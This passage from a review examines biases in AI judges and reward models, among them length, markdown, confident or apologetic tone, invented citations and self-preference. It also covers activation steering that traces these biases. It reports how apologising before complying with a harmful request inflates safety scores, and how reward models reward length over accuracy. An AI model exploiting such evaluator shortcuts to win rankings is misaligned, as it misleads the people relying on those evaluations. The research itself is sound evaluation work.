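| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 93% |

The percentages in the second column are best used to compare judges, because their size depends partly on the model's assumptions. GPT-4o mini's 73%, for example, is well below the 100% in the simpler test. The added clauses may also have swayed the judges by their confident tone rather than their length.

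Xu and colleagues conclude that this bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones, though "weak" would be safer than "absent". Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked all five accurate answers at the top despite an estimated lean towards elaboration. In the test, the best five answers were always more accurate than the rest, and strong judges recognised the false statements. A small lean could not outweigh that difference, but it might decide between two answers that are both accurate. Some of the samples are also tiny, with Claude Opus 4.8 judging only one set of 30 answers.

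The 2026 study *Judging the Judges* tested length preference using 50 pairs of answers that did not differ in accuracy. In each pair, a model had produced the longer answer by expanding the shorter one without adding facts. The longer answers were nearly three times as long on average. The study's bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

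Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost neutral in Xu and colleagues' test, with an estimated 55% chance of picking the elaborated answer. Its score of +0.40 here shows that a capable judge can still favour length when little else separates the answers. The two negative scores are weaker evidence of a preference for brevity. Claude's −0.12 is a margin of only six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance.

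As a control, the study cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that only counted words would also pass, so the control mainly shows that the judges with low bias scores were not ignoring completeness.

A scoring error distorted an earlier analysis of the expanded answers. The scoring treated the first answer as the longer one in every pair, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the second was longer. The current scores use the actual lengths.

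### Correlations that can miss the bias

Measurements on unedited answers can produce very different results. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring the bias.

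I doubt that these figures support even that conclusion. If length had no effect, chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 comparisons, yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is an error in combining the two orders. Suppose answer A is 100 words longer than answer B, and a judge always picks the longer answer. It picks the first slot when A comes first and the second slot when B does. If the calculation records the length difference as +100 both times, the two verdicts cancel out, and the correlation is zero even for a judge that always picks the longer answer.

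The correlation between a judge's verdicts and answer length should be compared with the same correlation for the correct labels. If longer answers are usually better, an unbiased judge's verdicts will correlate positively with length. If shorter answers are usually better, as in LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, a judge biased toward length can still pick the shorter answer most of the time, which makes the correlation negative. A correlation near zero is evidence against length bias only if the correlation for the labels is also near zero.

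Contreras (2026) used a different measure in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asking model judges and people to rate how verbose answers were. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all 2,500 answers from 25 models, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with average word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras describes this as an instance of verbosity bias.

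Much of this gap may come from noise in the human ratings. Their reliability was 0.31, where 1 is perfect, so even an ideal predictor of what people think could reach a correlation of only about 0.56 with the ratings. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives 0.79, close to the judges' figure. The human estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.73.

The ratings also do not show whether the judges reward length. A judge that equates verbosity with word count might, when asked to penalise verbosity, give lower scores to long answers, even those that need the length.

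### How human votes may teach a preference for length

Judges may have learned to favour length from people. In preference training, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher. Developers train chatbots to earn high scores from the reward model. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, usually because it is more complete. A reward model can then match their choices 60% of the time just by favouring longer answers, which is much easier than checking facts. It may go on rewarding length when the extra text is useless. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that found this shortcut in reward models.

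Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such patterns in data used to train four reward models. The clearest was a preference for lists: when only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. On the edited pairs, the correlation between a feature and the verdict averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. These averages cover all five features, so they do not show the effect of length alone.

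The researchers then trained the reward models further on examples that rejected the exaggerated answers. This reduced the average gap between the models' and people's preference for such answers from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Preference data can therefore change these biases, but this does not prove that it caused them.

Attempts to remove the preference can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each question had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words) and a much longer correct answer (477 words). An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often at both lengths.

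An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was the longer one. On a benchmark where correct answers tend to be longer, this bias would look like skill. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this caused the overcorrection.

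This evidence is less direct for judges such as GPT-4o, whose training involves much more than human votes. Their instructions can also encourage a preference for length. For example, the MT-Bench prompt includes depth and level of detail among the factors to consider. In the 2026 *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o's bias score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A judge that lists each answer's merits may find more to list in the longer one. Adding scores for criteria such as completeness and depth, and judging the answers in both orders, raised the score only to +0.28, so the step-by-step analysis seems to account for most of the change.

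## Preference for formatting, confident tone and cited authority

Headings, a confident tone and citations can raise the score a judge gives an answer without making the answer better. But headings can also help a reader find a step, a firm answer may reflect real knowledge, and a citation lets someone check a claim. Tests of style bias and authority bias therefore try to change the presentation without changing the facts.

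### Markdown and plain prose

The 2026 study *Judging the Judges* tested judges for formatting bias with 50 questions on five kinds of topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question twice with the same content, once in markdown and once in plain prose. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Factual questions | Creative writing |
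|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

Each topic has only 20 comparisons per judge, so small differences between topics mean little. But four of the five judges favoured markdown much more in maths than in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred markdown in maths and prose in stories, which its overall score of +0.10 hides.

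Headings and displayed equations probably help more in a derivation than in a story, so part of this preference may be reasonable. The main evidence against that explanation is the small human check, in which two people chose markdown 57% of the time. One of them was the study's author, and the two agreed on only 53% of the 30 pairs, about what chance would produce. If readers are that divided, readability is a poor explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing markdown on 97% of the same pairs. Llama chose markdown on 73% and called most of the rest ties. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown 96% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same rate as the two people.

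Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced this bias more than the other main methods in the study, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging each pair in both orders made little difference, because each answer keeps its formatting when the order changes. Combining step-by-step analysis with criterion scores and both orders left Claude at +0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.74.

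That combined method also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who looked only at agreement would see a large improvement and miss that Claude's preference for markdown was at least as strong as before. The study recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but it tested neither.

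When two answers have identical content, a judge has little besides presentation to compare. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether formatting could outweigh a mistake. They took 500 school maths problems and had a model typeset the wrong solution with headings, equations and a boxed answer, while leaving the correct solution in plain text. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The polished solution gives 90 pears instead of 290, for a total of 290 pieces of fruit instead of 490.

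Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution in 97.6% of pairs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. Yin and colleagues report no accuracy for the unedited pairs, so some of the errors may not be due to formatting. The judges rarely chose a wrong solution that was well formatted, which suggests that formatting matters most when two answers are close in quality.

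### Confident, emotional and apologetic answers

Yin and colleagues' test of confidence has the same design and uses 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The wrong answers sound certain, as in "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." The correct answers are supposed to sound unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. The test may be easier than intended, because the correct answer printed beside the one about hair and nails contains no hedge.

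Tests of emotional tone give mixed results. In CALM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually stopped choosing the better answer once it was made emotional. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Llama 3.1 8B scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and a sarcastic, gloomy rewrite lowered the average by only 0.07 points. Neutral, scholarly wording raised it by 0.17. The two tests used different models, but their formats could also explain the difference, because a slight penalty for tone can reverse a close comparison while barely moving an average score.

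Apologies can have a much larger effect when a judge grades safety. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so safe replies commonly include an apology. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges pairs of replies to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other risks, and asked which reply was safer. They added an apology for being unable to answer at the start of a reply and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. In one example, the reply apologises and then supplies the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

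In the first test, each judge compared a reply with a copy of it with an apology added, and the correct verdict was a tie. In the second, the researchers added the apology to all of one system's replies and measured how much its win rate against another system changed.

| Judge | Wins minus losses for the apologetic copy | Change in a system's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | +15 points |
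| GPT-4o | +83% | +13 points |
| GPT-4o mini | +76% | +12 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67% | +10 points |
| Mistral Large | +39% | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The results still show how a safety ranking can go wrong. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a system could gain 15 points by apologising before it complied.

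Agreement with people did not reveal the problem. It ranged from 62% to 71%, and the larger model in each family always agreed with people more than the smaller one did, but GPT-4o was no more resistant to apologies than GPT-4o mini. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match most of the human labels by detecting apologies. The agreement rate cannot distinguish such a judge from one that recognises harm.

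### Adding an invented citation

One question in *Inside the Unfair Judge* describes a man lying on soft moss and looking up at the trees, and asks where he is. The researchers edited the answer in two ways:

| Version | Main sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | "Moss and trees are typically found in a forest." |
| With an invented citation | "Moss and trees are typically found in a forest (Allen, 2011)." |
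| With a missing-citation tag | "Moss and trees are typically found in a forest [citation needed]." |

The second version ends with a reference for the invented source, and the third with a note that no cited source supports the claims. All three give the correct answer, a forest. Across 4,500 questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. Invented citations barely changed the average, raising it to 5.86, but the tags and notes calling attention to missing citations lowered it by 0.79 points, to 5.05. The drop was 1.25 points on biomedical questions and 0.41 on school maths.

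Citations had a larger effect in pairwise comparisons. Guiming Chen and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), and Ye and colleagues adopted their method for CALM. Yin and colleagues put invented citations into wrong answers to 500 TruthfulQA questions. One cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as showing that phones die if charged past 100%. The plain answer, that nothing in particular happens, is correct.

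They also tried two remedies. One warned the judge in the prompt about the bias under test. The other, called self-debiasing, had the judge look for bias in its first verdict and then decide again.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warned about authority bias | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

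With the ordinary prompt, Gemma performed at about chance. There is again no figure for the unedited pairs, and the rewriting made the correct answers more casual or hesitant. But Claude got 99.0% of pairs right in the confidence test, which also drew on TruthfulQA and weakened the correct answers. If the two sets of questions were similarly hard, the citations probably caused most of Claude's errors here.

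The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, and self-debiasing only 28. Claude's review often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still reported no bias because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. Self-debiasing worked better in the formatting test, where it raised all three judges' accuracy to between 95.6% and 98.4%, while a warning slightly lowered it. Self-debiasing can also work when the judge isn't told which bias to look for. Claude again reached 84.4% on the authority test when given definitions of all seven biases in the study, but only 80.8% when asked about "any systematic bias".

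The gains on authority need a further check because every invented citation in this test supports a wrong answer. A judge that always rejected the cited answer would score 100%. The warning to ignore whether an answer has references works for these pairs, but it is bad advice when the references are real. Adding pairs in which the correct answer has a genuine citation would show whether the warning makes a judge assess answers more carefully or only reject cited answers more often.

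Some judges penalise added sources. In safety tests, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attributed replies to Wikipedia and academic research and added a link to a generic "Online Safety" page. No judge clearly favoured the altered replies. Command R preferred the originals by 48 points and GPT-4 Turbo by 10, and the additions lowered a system's win rate by up to 8 points. The same vague source appeared on every reply, whatever its subject, so it may have looked less credible than a named study relevant to the question.

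### Tracing a bias inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* also examines what changes within a model when a cue lowers the score it gives. The study covers seven kinds of cue, including citations, emotional tone and claims about what earlier reviewers thought. The researchers had to establish that their edits had not made the answers worse before treating a change in score as bias.

The human check of lengthened answers also covered five other cues, again with 250 pairs each. The annotators rated factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that the two versions were equal. Every average fell between 2.94 and 3.04. Because finding no difference does not prove that none exists, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out an average difference of 0.30 or more in either direction for all six cues. For citations, this is good evidence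 that people saw little change in quality where the judge took off 0.79 points. The evidence would be weaker if the sample mixed favourable and unfavourable edits, because opposite reactions would cancel out.

The next step used the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. The researchers recorded these just before the judge gave its score, once for the original answer and once for the edited one. The typical difference between the two recordings gives a direction, *v*, for each cue. To find it, they used only pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points. They then changed the activations *h* at one layer while the judge was scoring:

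h′ = h + αv

The number *α* sets how much of the cue's direction is added to the judge's activations or subtracted from them. Adding the direction to the activations for an unedited answer made the judge score that answer as if the cue were present. Subtracting it from the activations for an edited answer returned the score almost to its original level.

In a control test, a push of the same size in a random direction had less than a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the change in scores. In a second control, a push in another cue's direction had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than one in the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. The directions are therefore partly specific to each cue and partly shared. The shared part might represent a general assessment that an answer is poor, which would also contribute to low scores that are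 fair.

The experiment shows that changing activations along these directions is enough to change scores. The researchers call this "interventional sufficiency" and do not claim that the judge's bias normally arises this way, or only this way. They steered three kinds of unfavourable cue, so the causal result may not extend to the others. Formatting was not among the seven kinds of cue studied.

The directions also helped to predict when an unfavourable cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, the prediction had an AUC of 0.82. AUC measures how well a method separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that saw only the text reached 0.63. The method requires access to the judge's activations.

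### When a citation is evidence

A citation is evidence for a claim if the source exists, supports the claim and is itself reliable. A judge that sees only the answer usually cannot check any of this unless its training covered the source. Zhou and colleagues define authority bias as preferring answers with citations regardless of whether they are correct. Giving credit for a source that the judge has checked is not a bias by that definition.

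One of Yin and colleagues' examples shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. The question asks what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The answer marked correct says, hesitantly, that vaccines and autism are not linked. The answer marked wrong says that the 1998 paper documented such a link. The paper is real, but the journal later retracted it and Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly, so knowing that the source exists is not enough to judge the answer. The wrong answer also responds more directly to a misleading question, so a judge might choose it for reasons other than authority.

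Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tested what judges detect in a reference list when they cannot open the sources. They used 169 pairs of answers to scientific questions and four open models as judges. In each pair, they damaged one answer's reference list and left its text unchanged.

Changing the publication years to future years, changing them to wrong past years, or shuffling the words in the titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Wrong past years reduced the preference more than future years did for every judge, even though a future publication date is impossible, possibly because random past years made the sources look outdated. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title pointed to the wrong page, changed the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was statistically significant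 for two of the four judges. The swap would mislead a reader who followed the links, but a judge without web access has little chance of noticing it.

### Where people respond to the same cues

People do not always check citations either. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. For a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The researchers added the results to a Bradley–Terry model, where a positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

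An answer that scores one unit higher than an otherwise equal answer on the study's standardised scale for supporting citations has a 57.1% chance of winning. For irrelevant citations, the chance is 56.8%. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have had other advantages. But if voters reward irrelevant citations, a judge that opened every link and discounted the irrelevant ones would agree with voters less often than a judge that only counted citations.

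Experts with access to the sources behaved differently. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, controlling for answer length and content, and found that the researchers slightly preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations overall. The four model judges favoured variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation, compared with 1.8 points for the researchers. Whether a judge appears to share people's taste in citations therefore depends on whose votes it is compared with.

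In the smaller set of 169 pairs, the human experts also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 points. The model judges showed no comparably strong effect. The sample is small and compares only two systems, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

Ignoring such mismatches would lower a judge's agreement rate only slightly, because only a minority of answers have them, but it would favour any system that often produces faulty reference lists.

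## Preference for the judge's own writing

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or it may have written the best answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the others. The eight judges also put Claude's answer first in 69% of their rankings, so its high ranking of itself was probably mostly deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, but it was also biased, because the other seven judges placed its answers even lower.

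Self-preference is a judge's liking for its own answers beyond what their quality justifies. Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points for models judging their own dictionary definitions. Determining how much of such a gap is bias requires a separate measure of quality, not just the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. Researchers have controlled for quality in four main ways: using human ratings, using questions with checkable answers, using pairs of equally good answers, and examining the judge's mistakes on other models' answers.

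### Human ratings

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with Chatbot Arena voters. For pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers, the counts were:

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voters preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| Voters preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with the voters in 94% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42% when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues use this difference of 52 percentage points as their measure of bias. GPT-4 had the largest value of the eight judges, and three judges had negative values.

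The effect on GPT-4's win rate is far smaller. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (87.6%) and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (89.9%), so its win rate was 2.3 percentage points higher when it was the judge.

Mistakes by the voters can also produce a large gap. Suppose a model's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and voters pick the worse answer in a random 10% of them. Most votes against the model are mistakes. A flawless judge would agree with the voters in 99% of the pairs where they chose the model's answer and 32% of the pairs where they didn't, a gap of 67 points without any bias.

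Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings in a regression. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = *δ* + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the judge wrote the answer) + *λ* (if a related model wrote it)

Here *δ* is the judge's general leniency, *β* is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and *γ* is self-preference, the extra credit it gives its own answers. In one illustration, *δ* is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

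Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each answer on up to six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low, mainly because it underrated their faithfulness. The overrating was small, but a difference of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale was about the size of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

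The regression assumes that people and the judge share any other leanings. If the judge likes long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, its length bias will look like self-preference. Noisy human ratings also correct only partly for quality, so some of a strong model's real advantage is counted in γ. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time.

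### Checkable answers

When each question has a known correct answer, we can check whether a judge was justified in choosing its own answer. Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 1,000 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct.

| Who was correct | Questions | Judge picked its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 900 | 855 |
| The rival | 100 | 60 |

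The judge picked its own answer in 915 of 1,000 comparisons, a raw win rate of 91.5%. Of these choices, 855 were justified and 60 were not. The judge also rejected 45 of its own correct answers, which offsets most of the 60 unjustified choices. Its true win rate is 90%, so the raw rate is only 1.5 points too high.

This judge is right 93% of the time when it picks its own answer, but in the same data, it still picks its own answer 60% of the time when that answer is wrong and the rival's is right.

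*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found both justified and unjustified self-preference. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, general knowledge and coding. On maths problems that only one of the two models got right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. More capable models made fewer mistakes, but they tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often, especially in maths and general knowledge.

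A model that fails to solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote it. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer is therefore not necessarily favouring its own writing.

### Other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the rival's correct answer. If the judge is just as likely to choose the other model's wrong answer, it has trouble with the question but no particular preference for its own writing.

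In the example above, suppose the judge prefers other models' wrong answers on 50 of the 100 questions it answered incorrectly. Then, of the 915 times it chose its own answer, 855 were justified, 50 were mistakes it would also have made in another model's favour, and 10 suggest self-preference. The 50 shared mistakes still distort scores, but they do not give the judge's own system an advantage over others that make the same errors.

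Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 16 judges and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results stayed statistically significant. The table shows a few of these results as the average probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer.

| Judge | Task | Its own inferior answer | Other models' inferior answers | Difference |
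|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths (MATH500) | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5 72B's 54% is lower than the 86% in the original study partly because Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts, while this test averages probabilities. The 54% is also rough because it is based on only 20 wrong answers.

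The 90% average hides large differences, because negative results offset positive ones. For Qwen2.5 72B, between 31% and 40% of the original figure remained on the three tasks it judged, and all three results stayed significant. In general, more of the self-preference remained in larger models.

GPT-5's labels of which summaries were inferior may partly explain why GPT-4 appears strongly biased against its own summaries. If GPT-5 favoured summaries by a model from the same company, it would have labelled only GPT-4's weakest summaries as inferior, and GPT-4's votes against them would have been justified.

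### Equally good answers

If two answers are equally good, a judge without self-preference should pick its own about as often as the other. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built such pairs from 20 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Human experts who checked difficult cases agreed with this sorting 80% of the time.

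Each judge compared its own answer with an equally good one in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they used pairs in which the judge had written neither answer, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it both times. They then subtracted the baseline from the first figure.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, and this difference of 30.7 points was the largest in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme. It chose itself both times in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

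Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, although they write that stronger models often have larger biases. Of the 13 judges that could reliably tell good answers from bad ones, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured other models' answers and three were roughly neutral. It is safer to conclude only that capable judges can still have this bias.

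The baseline seems unlikely to remove general preferences for length or style, although they say it does. It covers pairs in both directions, so the longer answer is the target as often as the shorter one, and a preference for length cancels out. That preference does not cancel out in the comparisons with the judge's own answers, so a judge that favors long answers but writes short ones would appear biased against its own. The baseline does correct for inconsistency, since a judge that often changes its verdict with the order of the answers will rarely choose any answer in both orders.

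Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average when four judges with a high bias had to pick a winner on each of five criteria, with the majority deciding.

### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues avoided having to decide which answers were equally good. They held each answer fixed and changed the judge:

answer rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

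If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the judge that wrote it ranks it second, that judge's bias is +3. All the judges tend to rank a good answer highly, so its quality cancels out in the difference. The researchers also corrected for the order of the answers.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
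| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The figure was almost the same, 1.26, when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without grading criteria.

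Claude Opus 5's bias is close to the largest this measure could show for it, even though it looks moderate. The other judges ranked its answers second on average, so it could raise them by only one place. GPT-5.6 Sol could raise its own answers by more than three places, because the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth on average. The measure is therefore better at detecting a bias than at comparing the size of the bias in strong and weak models.

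Biases were smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places on average. The raw rate can be very misleading here. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own conversation above 72.6% of the others after two turns but above only 29.9% after eight, because its conversations had become worse relative to the others. Its answer rank bias was still positive at every length.

This method treats the other judges' average as the fair rank, but that average may be wrong. If Claude Opus 5 correctly values a warning that the other models overlook, the method will count its better judgment as bias. Ratings from doctors could settle such cases, but the researchers had not completed that part of the study.

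### Do judges recognise their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They use "self-recognition" to mean that a model can distinguish its own text from other text, not that it has a sense of self.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from two collections. Each model then received two summaries of the same article, one of them its own. In response to separate prompts, it judged which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

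The experiment can also detect self-preference without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarize the same text, then compare the two summaries, and each gives its own a 65% chance of being better. These figures add up to 130%, rather than the 100% expected if both models judged by the same standard. The actual totals were above 100%, so at least one model in each pair was biased towards its own summaries, but the total does not show which.

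The researchers next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, which raised accuracy above 90%. The trained models that recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or comparing lengths, fit the same relationship.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Both scores come from the probabilities that the models give their answers, and the training made the models more confident in general, which could have raised both scores.

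*Know Thyself?* (2025) appears to contradict the claim that models recognise their own text. It showed models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Most scored below the study's baseline of 90% accuracy, and most rarely answered yes. Showing only one text explains much of the conflict. Panickssery and colleagues had also found that recognition fell when models saw a single summary, and that GPT-4 hardly ever identified a text as its own. A model may be able to distinguish which of two texts is more like its own writing but be unable to identify a text shown alone.

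Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested the causal claim more directly in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often.

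The substitutions probably didn't change the verdicts mainly by making the explanations worse. Human raters judged the original and edited versions equally good, and the same edits changed verdicts much less when a model judged answers by two other models.

A stronger disguise had the opposite effect, increasing both recognition and self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference should have disappeared if style were the whole explanation. They conclude that once the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. The synonym test still suggests that style plays some part, and the paraphrase could also have weakened the rival's argument.

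They then tested whether a judge would favor its own style over its own answer by attaching the judge's explanation to the rival's correct option and the rival's explanation to the judge's wrong one. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option when its explanation was in their own words, but the weaker models did not.

These results make self-recognition an ambiguous measure. A model asked which answer it wrote can pick the one it agrees with. Recognition and preference would then rise together because both depend on agreement, even if neither causes the other.

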